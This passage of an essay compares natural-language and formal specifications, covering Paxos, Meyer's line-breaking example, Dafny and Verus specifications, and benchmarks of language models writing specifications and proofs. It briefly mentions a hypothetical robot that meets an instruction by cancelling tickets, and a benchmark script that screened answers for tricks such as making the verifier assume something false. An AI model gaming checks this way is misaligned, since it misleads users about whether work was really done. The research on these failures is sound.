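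Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for this. Lamport had invented the algorithm, and the distinguished computer scientists Fred Schneider and Butler Lampson had commented on the text. Brooker builds databases for Amazon and knows Paxos well, yet admits he has made this mistake several times. Nobody reported the ambiguity to Lamport for about fourteen years. People reading an English description imagine a few typical runs, in which the faulty version works. It fails only with two proposers, a long delay and a particular choice of recipients.

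Still, this is only one paper about an unusually difficult subject, and not all of the paper's critics blame English. Yodaiken (2016), in *making paxos face facts*, complains that Lamport switches partway through to a second, much simpler algorithm "without much notice". If so, some of the confusion comes from how Lamport's paper is organised.

Errors also survive in more mathematical writing. Lamport and a colleague published a proof for a variant called Disk Paxos, and when Mauro Jaskelioff later encoded it so that a computer could check it, he found about a dozen small errors. A similar check of Lamport's proofs about synchronising clocks found only a couple. In both cases, the mechanical check found mistakes that careful experts had missed. This supports Dijkstra's preference for formal texts because machines can check them, a reason he did not stress in his essay. Brooker (2025) returns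 to the Paxos case when he discusses Dijkstra, and agrees with him that natural language is imprecise and that symbols are powerful.

### The concierge robot

The opposite case is Syme's instruction to an imaginary "concierge robot" to get its owner to every flight on time. By the standards of Paxos this is very incomplete, because it leaves the robot to decide when to leave, how to travel and what to do if the road is closed. Syme thinks much of this openness is good. He distinguishes useful generality from missing specificity, where the instruction leaves out something the person needed it to say. Leaving the robot free to choose a train or a taxi is useful if the owner is happy with either, but the instruction should have ruled out taxis if they make the owner sick.

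Syme compares programming of this kind to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions that a solution has to meet and a program called a solver looks for one that does. Pascal Van Hentenryck lists aircraft assembly, port logistics and workforce scheduling among the uses of constraint programming. Perlin gives an everyday example in *Getting to know your robot*. If you tell a robot that you like the sad songs first, it should be able to arrange your song list without being told how. You haven't said how to order the sad songs themselves, so the robot can put them in any order.

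Suppose the robot's owner has to be at the airport by 9:00, and a taxi takes 40 minutes and a train 60. If *d* is the departure time and *t* is the journey time, the condition is *d* + *t* ≤ 9:00. Any taxi that leaves by 8:20 and any train that leaves by 8:00 satisfy it equally well.

Suppose the owner adds "take the 7:45 train". The instruction is more precise, and on most days it works just as well. But on the day of a rail strike, the robot has to either disobey or miss the flight, even though a taxi would have got there in time. An extra condition can only remove behaviours that the old instruction permitted. It improves the instruction if the owner would have disliked all the behaviours it removes, but makes it worse if it rules out the taxi on the day of the strike. This is why Syme thinks that "the art is often in specifying less, not more", and that adding detail can harm a program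 written in natural language.

But the same reasoning shows when more detail is needed. The robot could take its owner to the airport at three in the morning every time, hire a limousine for 400 euros, or cancel all the owner's tickets so that there is no flight to be late for. All of these satisfy the words of the instruction, but most owners would want to exclude them. The instruction can therefore leave open the means the owner does not care about, such as which train to take, but it should cover the things the owner does care about, such as money and sleep.

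The comparison with constraint programming is also limited, because a solver starts with constraints that someone has already written in a formal language, so there is no doubt about what counts as a solution. A concierge robot would have to infer the constraints from an English sentence and general knowledge about what travellers want, and could get them wrong.

Researchers who study that translation find it hard even to judge the results. In *joining forces on natural language formulations and evaluations*, a message to a constraint-programming mailing list, Guns (2026) describes a five-year project, now nearing its end, that worked partly on turning natural-language problem descriptions into constraint models. The biggest challenge, Guns writes, was to collect suitable descriptions and define how to evaluate the constraint models that language models produced. The group was on its third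 attempt and did not believe that any single laboratory could get it right. This difficulty with evaluation doesn't show that language models translate badly.

In *On Natural Language Programming*, the earlier of the two posts, Syme (2025) claims that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people. He asks whether clarity should replace symbols as the standard. Lamport's paper poses a problem for this proposal, since it was clear and well written by most standards and programmers still built the wrong algorithm from it. However, implementing Paxos makes very different demands from getting to an airport. There are many good ways to get to an airport, and a traveller can usually tell when something is going wrong, whereas in Paxos a single rare sequence of messages can corrupt the data without anyone noticing.

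### Wanted and unwanted gaps

The wording of an instruction cannot show whether a gap in it is useful generality or a missing detail. "Keep one record for each customer" leaves open which record to keep. If the records are identical, any will do, but if one contains an old address, the choice matters. Only the people who want the program can decide whether a gap matters, and they may disagree. For example, a business traveller may want the freedom to take a taxi across the country, but the company paying for it may object.

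In principle, someone could tell useful generality from omission before anything goes wrong by asking the owner whether each behaviour the instruction permits would be acceptable. If the owner rejected even one, the instruction would be missing something; otherwise, its openness would be useful generality. In practice there are far too many behaviours to check, and the worst are often those that nobody has thought of. The owner's answers can also change. A shop may not care whether its order numbers are consecutive until an accountant starts using gaps in the sequence to look for missing invoices.

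A writer can also misjudge whether a gap in an instruction is safe. Lamport deliberately let proposers use different acceptors in the two phases, so they can replace an acceptor that has failed. That is safe only if acceptors keep a record of the highest-numbered proposal, because keeping only the latest can lose data. So whether one sentence can safely be left open can depend on how a programmer reads another sentence several paragraphs away.

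With Paxos, though, people could find the fault before a bank lost money. The requirement that the group choose only one value was exact, so a model checker could test many permitted behaviours against it. The owner of a concierge robot could make "on time" equally exact, but would find it much harder to write down everything else that makes a journey acceptable. Most owners would discover what they had omitted by watching the robot. That is fine if the result is a dull train journey, but less so if the robot has cancelled a ticket that the owner cannot get back.

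### Openness in formal specifications

Formal specifications also leave things open, often deliberately. The two `assert` lines in the duplicates example don't specify the order of the result. Someone who doesn't care about the order is right to leave it out because, as Syme notes, more programs will then satisfy the specification and the programmer can pick the fastest.

Two competent readers of a formal specification will agree on whether it permits a particular behaviour. An English instruction can leave this unclear. For example, people could argue about whether a robot that cancels the tickets has obeyed "get me to every flight on time". Whether an instruction is in English or a formal notation, it can still be unclear whether its author would accept everything it permits.

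The other uncertainty can trouble even experts. Lamport observes that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety requirement, that is, any requirement that something bad never happens. If all the acceptors in Paxos ignored every message, they would never choose two values. To rule this out, a specification also needs a liveness requirement, that something good eventually happens. In *Paxos Made Simple*, Lamport states the liveness goal only roughly, and tells readers so.

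ezyang (2010) describes a case from the theory of programming languages. One mathematical account of a small language called PCF allowed for an operation known as "parallel or". This operation takes two calculations and gives the answer "true" as soon as either of them does, even if the other never finishes. A computer that runs the calculations one after the other cannot do this, because it might start with the one that never finishes. Nobody needed to argue about whether the account allowed parallel or. But researchers puzzled for some time over whether to add the operation to the language or to change the account so as to exclude it.

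## What a formal specification settles and what it can get wrong

In 1985, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argued that software specifications need more rigour than prose can give them, using a program that breaks text into lines as his example. The program came from a 1969 paper by Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, about constructing programs and proving them correct. Naur described the task in a few lines of English. The program receives words separated by blanks or line breaks and arranges them into new lines. It may break a line only between words, it should fill each line as far as possible, and no line may be longer than a fixed maximum. Naur followed this description with a program and a proof that the program met the requirements.

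It's easy to miss that the rules don't cover words longer than the maximum. If the maximum is five characters and the text is "see elephant", the eight-letter second word doesn't fit on any line and the program isn't allowed to split it, so no output obeys all the rules.

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart returned to the problem in a defence of software testing, as Adrian Colyer recounts in *On formalism in specifications*, a blog post about Meyer's paper of the same name. Some computer scientists at the time thought only proofs were good enough, since a test can reveal a bug but can't show that there are none. Goodenough and Gerhart replied by finding significant errors in programs whose authors had proved them correct. They found seven errors in Naur's program, ranging from minor to serious. They thought the English description caused part of the trouble, so they very carefully wrote a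 longer one. Meyer chose this version as his target because he considered it about as careful as prose specifications get.

### Faults in a careful description

According to Colyer, Meyer still found six of his seven "sins" of specification in Goodenough and Gerhart's text. *The seven sins of a specifier* (2014), a blog post that quotes his definitions, lists them as noise, silence (Meyer's word for omission), overspecification, contradiction, ambiguity, forward reference and wishful thinking. Wishful thinking means a requirement that nobody could realistically check a program against, such as "the layout must be pleasing".

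The ambiguity concerns words that are too long. Goodenough and Gerhart noticed that Naur's shorter description didn't cover them, so they required the program to report an error and to follow the usual output rules up to the "point of the error". But that point can be read in two ways. If the limit is five letters and the input is "see elephant", one programmer's program might print only "see", the last acceptable word. Another's might also print "eleph", because the program can't detect the error until it reaches the sixth letter. Both programs follow the instruction, so Goodenough and Gerhart introduced a new ambiguity when they repaired Naur's omission.

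The overspecification is a special character that marks the end of the text. Only some computers of the day needed one, so the character is part of one possible solution, not part of the problem of breaking text into lines.

A milder fault is noise. The description calls a word a "non-empty sequence" of characters, and one line later uses "one or more characters" for the same idea. In a specification, this variation may make a careful reader wonder whether the two phrases are meant to differ, even though it would be good style in an essay.

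Some of Meyer's complaints are too harsh. He says the description contradicts itself by calling the input a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. A reader of Colyer's post replied that the description makes the input a stream of characters and adds that it can be viewed as a sequence of words, which is not a contradiction. Colyer also found a slight error in the English definitions in Meyer's essay, even though the essay is about the need for precision. Meyer defines noise as text that carries no relevant information, then counts "remorse" as a kind of noise, although remorse means adding a relevant condition later than it should have come.

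### Better English from mathematics

Meyer then specified the problem formally, in terms of sets and relations. The limit on line length shows how this works. If the output *s* has *n* characters and a line may hold at most *M*, the condition is:

> for every *i* from 1 to *n* − *M*, at least one of *s*[*i*], *s*[*i*+1], …, *s*[*i*+*M*] is a line break

With *M* = 5, any six consecutive characters must include a line break, so no line can have more than five. The condition applies to the whole output without defining "line", which Goodenough and Gerhart explain only in passing near the end of their text.

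A specification written this way describes a relation between inputs and outputs, which raises the question of which inputs have an output at all. Here, they are the inputs without an overlong word. Meyer could then state this in a new English version. In it, the output differs from the input only in having a single blank or line break wherever the input has one or more blanks or line breaks. Every stretch of *M* + 1 characters includes a line break, and the number of line breaks is as small as possible. If some word is too long, the program processes the text up to the *M*th letter of that word and reports an error. If *M* is 5, the program therefore prints "see" and "eleph" for "see elephant", and nobody has to guess where the point of the error is.

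Meyer concluded that "mathematical specification of a problem usually leads to a better natural-language description", because the notation prompts questions that a writer of prose might never ask. This is close to Dijkstra's claim that notation helps people think, and Meyer gives a worked example. But he already knew where Naur, Goodenough and Gerhart had gone wrong in their earlier attempts at the problem. A third attempt in English might also have improved on the second, so it is unclear from this case how much of the improvement came from the notation.

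Meyer thought English was "hopelessly inadequate" for rigour but easy to understand, so he wanted a specification to consist of a short English description and a formal text for the fine points. One of Colyer's readers thought this was dangerous because many people would ignore the mathematics and work from the ambiguous English. The reader would have preferred a single mathematical specification that people can read, but conceded that most published examples aren't readable.

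### Soundness and completeness

Naur worked out his proof by hand. Today a program verifier can check each step, which catches errors in the proof but not in the specification.

A specification is unsound if it rejects some correct behaviour and incomplete if it accepts some incorrect behaviour. Avoiding only one of these faults is trivial, since a specification that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete.

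Lahiri gives an example that fooled expert reviewers. GPT-4 had written a specification in Dafny for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It begins:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The word `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `&&` means "and", and the arrow `==>` means "if … then". So if a number is in the result, it must be in both lists. Another line requires that the result contain no duplicates. The reviewers labelled the specification "strong".

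If *a* is [1,2,3] and *b* is [2,3,4], the right answer is [2,3], and the specification accepts it. But it also accepts the empty list, as the first `assert` line in the duplicates example does. A verifier could prove that a program that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification for every input.

Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which means "if and only if", fixes this. Now a number must be in the result whenever it is in both lists. Since 2 and 3 are in both, the empty list no longer meets the specification.

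Lahiri measures both properties with tests. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, the tester alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. Here is how the two versions do on some possible outputs for these lists:

| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | accepts | accepts |
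| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [2,3,4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2,3] | rejects | rejects |
| [3,2] | accepts | accepts |

Of the five altered outputs, the original specification rejects two and the corrected one rejects four. The corrected version still accepts [3,2], which is a fault only if the person cares about the order. If they don't, rejecting [3,2] would make the specification unsound. Lahiri reports completeness as a fraction because a task may have several right answers, and altering one can produce another. A perfect specification can therefore score 80 percent.

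Automated checks of this kind also found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that they had missed. However, the quality of a check is limited by the quality of its tests. Lahiri points out that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make, and these are hard to invent.

People are more likely to notice an unsound postcondition, which rejects correct results, than an incomplete one, which accepts wrong results. When a correct program fails to verify because of an unsound postcondition, its programmer will want to know why. With an incomplete one, the verifier can report success on a wrong program, and nobody has a reason to look further.

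### From specification to verified program

Proving that a program meets its specification used to take so much expert labour that few programmers attempted it. Language models can now do much of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model can write both a program and a proof, given only a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding.

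One task is to add two binary numbers. The specification defines a valid number as a list of 0s and 1s and explains how to convert such a list to an integer, with the least significant digit first, so that [1,1] is 3 and [0,0,1] is 4. It then requires that the result be a valid list whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. It doesn't describe how to carry digits, so the model has to work that out. The specification also permits [0,0,1,0] as an answer for 4, even though the final zero is unnecessary.

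The researchers assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean, from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. After quality checks, they kept 10,868 for their experiments. Each model received a specification with gaps for the program and proof. A script checked its answer for known tricks, such as telling the verifier to assume something false, which would allow anything to be proved. Then the verifier checked the answer, and the model received any errors and tried again. On most tasks, each model had five attempts.

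At least one of nine models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The Lean figure excludes a large set of weaker specifications, scored separately. The best single model reached 67.5 percent in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean (both GPT-5). Pooling the nine models' results is still fair because the verifier identifies the successful answers, so a user could run all nine and keep whichever program passes, at nine times the cost.

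The differences between the languages probably have little to do with how well each expresses what a person wants. Dafny uses mathematical integers, which can be arbitrarily large, whereas Verus programs must handle the limited size of machine integers. In Lean, models had been trained mostly on mathematical theorems and less on programs. Newer models would presumably do better than these nine, which all date from 2025 or earlier. On the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct, the best model's success rate had already risen from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent with Opus 4.1.

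On one set of tasks, the researchers also gave the models an English description along with the formal specification, but this brought no significant improvement. The share of Dafny tasks that at least one model solved was 87.3 percent without the English and 86.6 percent with it, and in Verus the share fell from 46.8 to 37.8 percent. A model succeeded if it satisfied the formal specification, so the description could help only as a hint about how to write the program or proof. A model would have gained nothing by using anything in the description that the person wanted but the specification lacked, so these results don't show that the English was worthless.

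Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful answers, five for each language and source. The specification was too weak in roughly 9 percent of them and badly translated in another 15 percent, usually by a model converting it from one language to another. So in about a quarter of the sample, the verifier had confirmed a program for a task other than the intended one. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, models sometimes wrote one. The researchers rightly do not count this as cheating, since the models had met the specification they received.

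### From prose to specification

The vericoding experiment starts with a finished specification. Most people start with a description in their own words, which a person or a model has to translate into a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. A coding agent read each problem in English and had to write a Verus precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition. The agent didn't have to solve the problem.

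The paper illustrates the possible faults with a much simpler task than the ones in the benchmark. Given a sorted list and a number, find the leftmost position of that number, counting from 0, or return −1 if it isn't there. In the list [10,20,20,20,30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1. Four specifications get this wrong:

- A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before rejects this list, because 20 occurs three times.
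- A precondition that checks only the length of the list accepts [3,2,3], which isn't sorted.
- A postcondition that requires a position in the list rejects −1, the correct answer for 24.
- A postcondition that requires only that the position contain a 20 accepts position 3.

With the last of these, a verifier could certify a program that finds the wrong 20. The overly strict precondition is just as dangerous because the mistake can go unnoticed. A proof covers only the inputs the precondition allows, so a program could pass verification and still fail on every list with a repeated number.

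To judge the agents' specifications, the researchers needed examples of right and wrong behaviour. Codeforces supplies official tests with correct outputs. It also allows hacking, in which competitors look for an input that breaks another competitor's program after it has passed the official tests. A successful hack provides a valid input and a wrong output that a real program produced. Lahiri wants natural mistakes like these for measuring completeness. Hacks that the site rejected as invalid are also useful, since a good precondition should reject them too.

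The problems averaged more than 200 tests each. The agent saw only three, all showing cases the specification should accept, and its specification counted as correct only if it got every test right. The agent had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 percent. Three models with openly available weights scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, partly because many of their specifications weren't valid Verus. The budget may also have lowered the scores of the more expensive models.

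Many of the faulty specifications were too permissive. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether its specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs. Testing whether the specifications also rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered its score by almost 19 points and Gemini's by less than 5.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often write a correct program for a problem it had failed to specify correctly. Of 187 problems for which its specification was faulty, it solved 153 (82 percent) in Python. The comparison somewhat favours Python, because a program only has to give right answers to valid inputs, while a specification also has to reject wrong answers and invalid inputs, including ones the program would never produce or receive. Models have also seen far more Python than Verus.

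A model can check a specification, but this can't replace tests with known answers. In one trial, GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications. Of 191 that were valid Verus but demonstrably wrong, it passed 49 as correct, or about a quarter. The check is still worth running because it catches the other three quarters and costs very little.

### Specifications that caught real bugs

A specification can be useful without being complete. For example, Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models write postconditions, which they tested on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri reports that the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an older tool, Daikon, had missed. Daikon infers which conditions always hold from a program's runs, so if the program is consistently wrong, Daikon can treat the error as a rule. A model given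 an English description of what the code is for has a chance of writing a postcondition that the faulty code violates.

These postconditions missed seven in eight bugs, so they are not enough on their own. But developers had written the descriptions anyway, and turning them into checks takes little human effort. Even the incomplete specification for common elements would catch a program that returned [2,3,4].

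Some later systems reduce the number of conditions people have to read. ClassInvGen writes conditions that must hold for a whole data structure after every operation, for example that a shop's customer list never contains the same customer number twice. Lahiri thinks one well-chosen condition of this kind can replace hundreds of conditions on single functions. VeriStruct went further and produced both specifications and proofs for nearly all the functions in 11 Verus modules.

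3DGen, the system that turns English documents about network protocols into verified parsers, remains the best example of getting from an English description to a proof. It has handled formats including DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and parts of TLS, which encrypts web traffic. A parser reads whatever a stranger sends it, so attackers can exploit one that mishandles malformed messages. The proof rules out errors such as reading beyond the end of a message.

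Network formats are also unusually suitable for this. Standards bodies debate the wording of the documents that define them, and 3DGen translates those documents into a notation that can describe little except data formats, so there are fewer ways to go wrong. Most requests for software are shorter and vaguer, and cover more kinds of behaviour. Lahiri, who worked on 3DGen and most of the other systems in this part of the article, admits that it isn't clear what a postcondition should look like for a program that reacts to events.

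### Who can say that the specification is right

All these measurements depend on someone having already decided what counts as correct. On Codeforces, the problem setters decided this and recorded it as tests. The shop that wants to remove duplicates has no such record, so the only way to find out what it considers correct is to ask.

Meyer's line-breaking program shows what is left for the user to do, even after a skilled specifier has finished. His version asks for as few line breaks as possible. Suppose that a line can hold five characters and the text is "to be or not". Three lines are the minimum, but there are two ways to get there:

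| Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|
| to be | to |
| or | be or |
| not | not |

Both layouts satisfy Meyer's conditions. Naur had required the program to fill each line as far as possible. Most people would take that to mean starting at the top and moving to the next line when the next word doesn't fit, which produces only the first layout. So the formal treatment removed several faults from the description but also slightly changed the requirement.

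A verifier can't determine whether this matters. It could prove that a program always uses the fewest lines, and the proof would hold for either layout. A second formal specification, requiring lines to be filled from the top, would settle the layout, but someone would have to decide whether that specification was the right one. However many specifications are added, a person will still have to compare the last one with what they had in mind, which isn't written in any notation.

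The comparison is also harder than it sounds. Experts who could read Dafny missed a one-way arrow, and most people who want software can't read Dafny. Translating the specification back into English would restore the ambiguities that the notation removed. Concrete cases are easier to judge, which is why the tool TiCoder asks its users to approve or reject sample outputs. Someone who has never seen a formal specification can look at the two layouts above and say whether the second is acceptable. It might suit a shop printing labels, but the author of a letter would probably question the short first line.

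## How language models fill in what an instruction leaves out

Most people who ask for software never see a specification. They type a sentence or two and expect the machine to understand them as a colleague would. The strongest claim for language models is that this expectation is now reasonable. People can give each other loose instructions because they share much context, and a model trained on a large part of what people have written has learned much of it. Hill's everyday instructions went wrong in 1972 because computers had no information about washing hair, but that is no longer a problem.

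In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how far models can fill in what an instruction leaves out, using tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user asks the model to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. The request doesn't mention that each person will hear only one stereo channel, or that the phone's audio balance is set well to the right. In a run printed in the paper, the model checked the audio settings without being told to, merged the two channels, centred the balance and restarted the podcast.

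Models don't always meet requirements that an instruction leaves unstated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the hidden requirements in 48.3 percent of them. They kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, so that figure isn't a success rate for everyday requests. Newer versions weren't reliably better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.1 20.5 percent and GPT-5.2 33.7 percent.

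### A choice among readings

A model doesn't need to list the possible readings of a request and pick one. It assigns probabilities to tokens, and so indirectly to every program it could write. If you group those programs by what they do, each group corresponds to a reading:

> P(reading | prompt) = the sum of P(program | prompt) over all programs that behave according to that reading

Training determines the probability a language model assigns to each possible program. Programmers who write "remove duplicates" usually want to keep one copy of each item, so programs that do this get most of the probability.

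Suppose a model gives 95 percent probability to programs that keep one copy, and 95 percent of the people who type the request want such a program. Sampling from the model's probabilities will satisfy 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent of them, while always keeping one copy will satisfy 95 percent. If the request can't be clarified, always choosing the most common reading is the better policy, and training that rewards correct answers would tend to push models towards it. But for people like the shop owner who wants only the customers who ordered exactly once, this policy lowers the chance of getting the right program from 5 percent to zero.

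A model can also guess correctly what a person wants without the person having conveyed it. Suppose two shops type the same words, but one wants [1,2,3,4] and the other wants [1,3,4]. If the model returns [1,2,3,4] to both by default, the first shop gets what it wanted. But it would have received the same list if it had wanted [1,3,4], so its words did not convey which list it wanted.

An instruction can leave something out and still convey intent if the writer knows what the default is. For example, a programmer who has learned that models keep one copy of each duplicated item can write "remove duplicates" without specifying that one should remain. This works only if the default stays the same, so the stability of models' choices matters as well as how often those choices match what people want.

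### Sixty requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured both for three jobs that companies give to language models: advising travellers, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They drew up 20 requirements for each job. About a third came from prompts published by developers. GPT-4o suggested the rest by brainstorming likely failures and criticising the work of smaller models. The researchers kept a suggestion if at least one of three human annotators thought it important. For example, the travel adviser should mention visa rules, warn about bad weather and not handle bookings.

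The researchers arranged the 20 requirements in a circle. Each prompt stated ten neighbouring requirements and omitted the other ten, and the next prompt moved one place round the circle, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Three models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, answered 100 test inputs with each prompt. A short program or another language model then checked every answer against all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. A human reviewed 1,095 of the checking model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6 percent.

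Omitting a requirement lowered compliance by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and in the worst case by 93.1. But Yang and colleagues also found that models often did what nobody had asked for. They counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98 percent of the answers met it without any mention in the prompt. By this standard, the models guessed 41.1 percent of the unstated requirements, with large differences between kinds:

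| Kind of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |

Format is probably easiest because preferences such as "begin with a summary" vary little between jobs, so developers can train them into a model once. A conditional requirement, such as warning about the weather, depends on the case. The 22.9 percent for these may be too high, because the checker passed an answer whenever a requirement did not apply to it. A model that never mentioned visas would still pass the visa requirement for every question about a domestic trip.

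People also tend to forget conditional requirements, which made up only 14.3 percent of the requirements in the published prompts. The models guessed 65.2 percent of all the requirements in those prompts, so developers had spent much of their effort asking for things they would have got anyway. Similarly, a model will probably format the shop's emailed receipts nicely without being asked, but nobody has told it what to do about a customer with no email address.

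The 41.1 percent figure depends heavily on the choice of jobs and requirements. When the researchers repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans, the models guessed only 25.1 percent. The general pattern held in that experiment and for a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Defaults that change

A developer who finds that a model already writes text that is easy to skim may reasonably leave that requirement out of the prompt. But when OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text. A product that relied on this default would have got worse even though its prompt stayed the same.

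Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 to see how common such losses were. Most updates left compliance about the same or improved it. But compliance with unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9 percent of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. On the two additional jobs, the rates were 4.3 percent for unstated requirements and 2.3 percent for stated ones.

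A change elsewhere in the prompt can have a similar effect. Compliance with an unstated requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than double that for stated requirements. Conflicts between requirements explain part of this variation. When conflicting requirements were removed, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but remained above 7 for unstated ones. So adding a line about tone can change whether a travel adviser mentions safety.

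Wolfram's command for deleting duplicates also has a default, but Wolfram has published it, so a programmer can look it up and complain if it changes. Nobody publishes a complete list of what a language model does when its instructions leave something out, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The alternative is to read the model's answers and look for faults, which takes longer than most people would expect. Suppose a requirement applies to 20 percent of inputs and the model violates it in half of those. Each answer then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and the chance that *N* answers all look fine is 0.9 to the power *N*. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure of catching the fault has to read 29 answers carefully, the smallest *N* that brings this chance below 5 percent, and repeat the check after every update.

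### Stating everything

Users can write all their requirements down, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. With a single requirement in the prompt, models met it 98.7 percent of the time. When the prompt stated 19, average compliance fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o's answers therefore violated almost three of the 19 on average.

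Some of the requirements conflict. For example, an explanation of code that suits a beginner has less room for error handling and software libraries. But GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points even though no other requirement on the list obviously conflicted with it. A long list seems to make a model more likely to neglect individual items.

For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend leaving some requirements out on purpose. Their program searched for the best subset to state, and it improved Llama's overall compliance by 3.8 percent with prompts a little over half as long. The result supports Syme's advice to specify less, but the program could identify safe omissions only because it had the full list of requirements and an automatic check for each. Somebody still had to write the whole specification before part of it could be left out of the prompt.

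The three main models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Later models may well handle longer lists. It is less clear that their defaults are more stable, since the uneven results from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 on the iPhone tasks suggest that a new version can stop doing something its predecessor did without being asked.

### Ten programs with the same mistake

When a model writes code, researchers can study its guesses more directly by making the same request many times and comparing what the programs do. Several research groups have used this to test whether a request is unclear. They reasoned that if a description allows two readings, repeated samples should include programs that follow each one, so disagreement among the programs suggests the request is unclear.

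Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They treat two programs as the same if both return the same output for every input in a set of tests. They use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where all the programs a model writes for an underspecified task are the same by this measure. The collapse is harmless if the programs behave as the person intended, and harmful otherwise.

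In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that find the largest number of any kind, which would return 7.5 for [3, 7.5, "pear", 5]. The intended answer was the largest whole number, 5. The description leaves out the rule that decimals don't count, and the model's answers give no sign that another reading is possible.

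The study covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. For each task, each model wrote programs one at a time, at a fairly high temperature of 0.8, until a program behaved differently from the earlier ones or the model reached its limit, usually ten programs. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP (378 short Python exercises) and LiveCodeBench (programming-competition problems). The LiveCodeBench problems were too recent for the models to have seen in training.

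Richter and Papadakis used both original and altered descriptions. Each MBPP exercise had three altered versions, one ambiguous, one incomplete and one contradictory. No program can satisfy a contradictory description, so it is not underspecified in the usual sense, but they group it with the other two. On the altered exercises, all ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. With 25 programs, the figure was still between 23.8 and 61.6 percent.

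Many of these agreements were harmless. The results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten programs show how many were not:

| Tasks | All ten agree (altered) | All ten agree and are wrong (altered) | All ten agree and are wrong (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
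| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

When the ten programs agreed on an ambiguous MBPP exercise, they were right slightly more than half the time. When they agreed on a contradictory one, they were wrong almost nine times out of ten. On LiveCodeBench, the alterations made no real difference, because its problems are hard and the model often made the same mistake ten times even when the description was complete.

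Across all three models, harmful collapse affected about 3 percent or more of the original HumanEval tasks, 10 to 16 percent of MBPP (10 to 11 percent according to another passage in the paper) and 18 to 32 percent of LiveCodeBench. It affected 23 to 55 percent of the altered MBPP exercises.

The rates for altered tasks should be read with care, because a program counts as wrong if it differs from what the original description asked for, and the alteration may have removed the only clue to that. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which uses its own set of altered descriptions, includes an exercise that originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits. The altered version asks for the product of the digits. For 3526, the original answer is 15, but a sensible person reading the altered version would say 180, so it would be unfair to blame a model for doing the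 same. The person who wanted 15 still gets the wrong program, and seeing the model produce the same program ten times would falsely reassure them.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* also provides evidence that disagreement among a model's programs can indicate an unclear request. When GPT-4 worked from clear HumanEval descriptions, 14.1 percent of the pairs of programs for the same task gave different test results, compared with 28.3 percent when the descriptions were ambiguous. The tasks include the duplicates exercise, which here specifies the order of the result but still allows both readings. Richter and Papadakis likewise found that altered descriptions increased disagreement on average. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at the request again, but a request may still be unclear when the programs agree.

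### What 29 agreeing samples show

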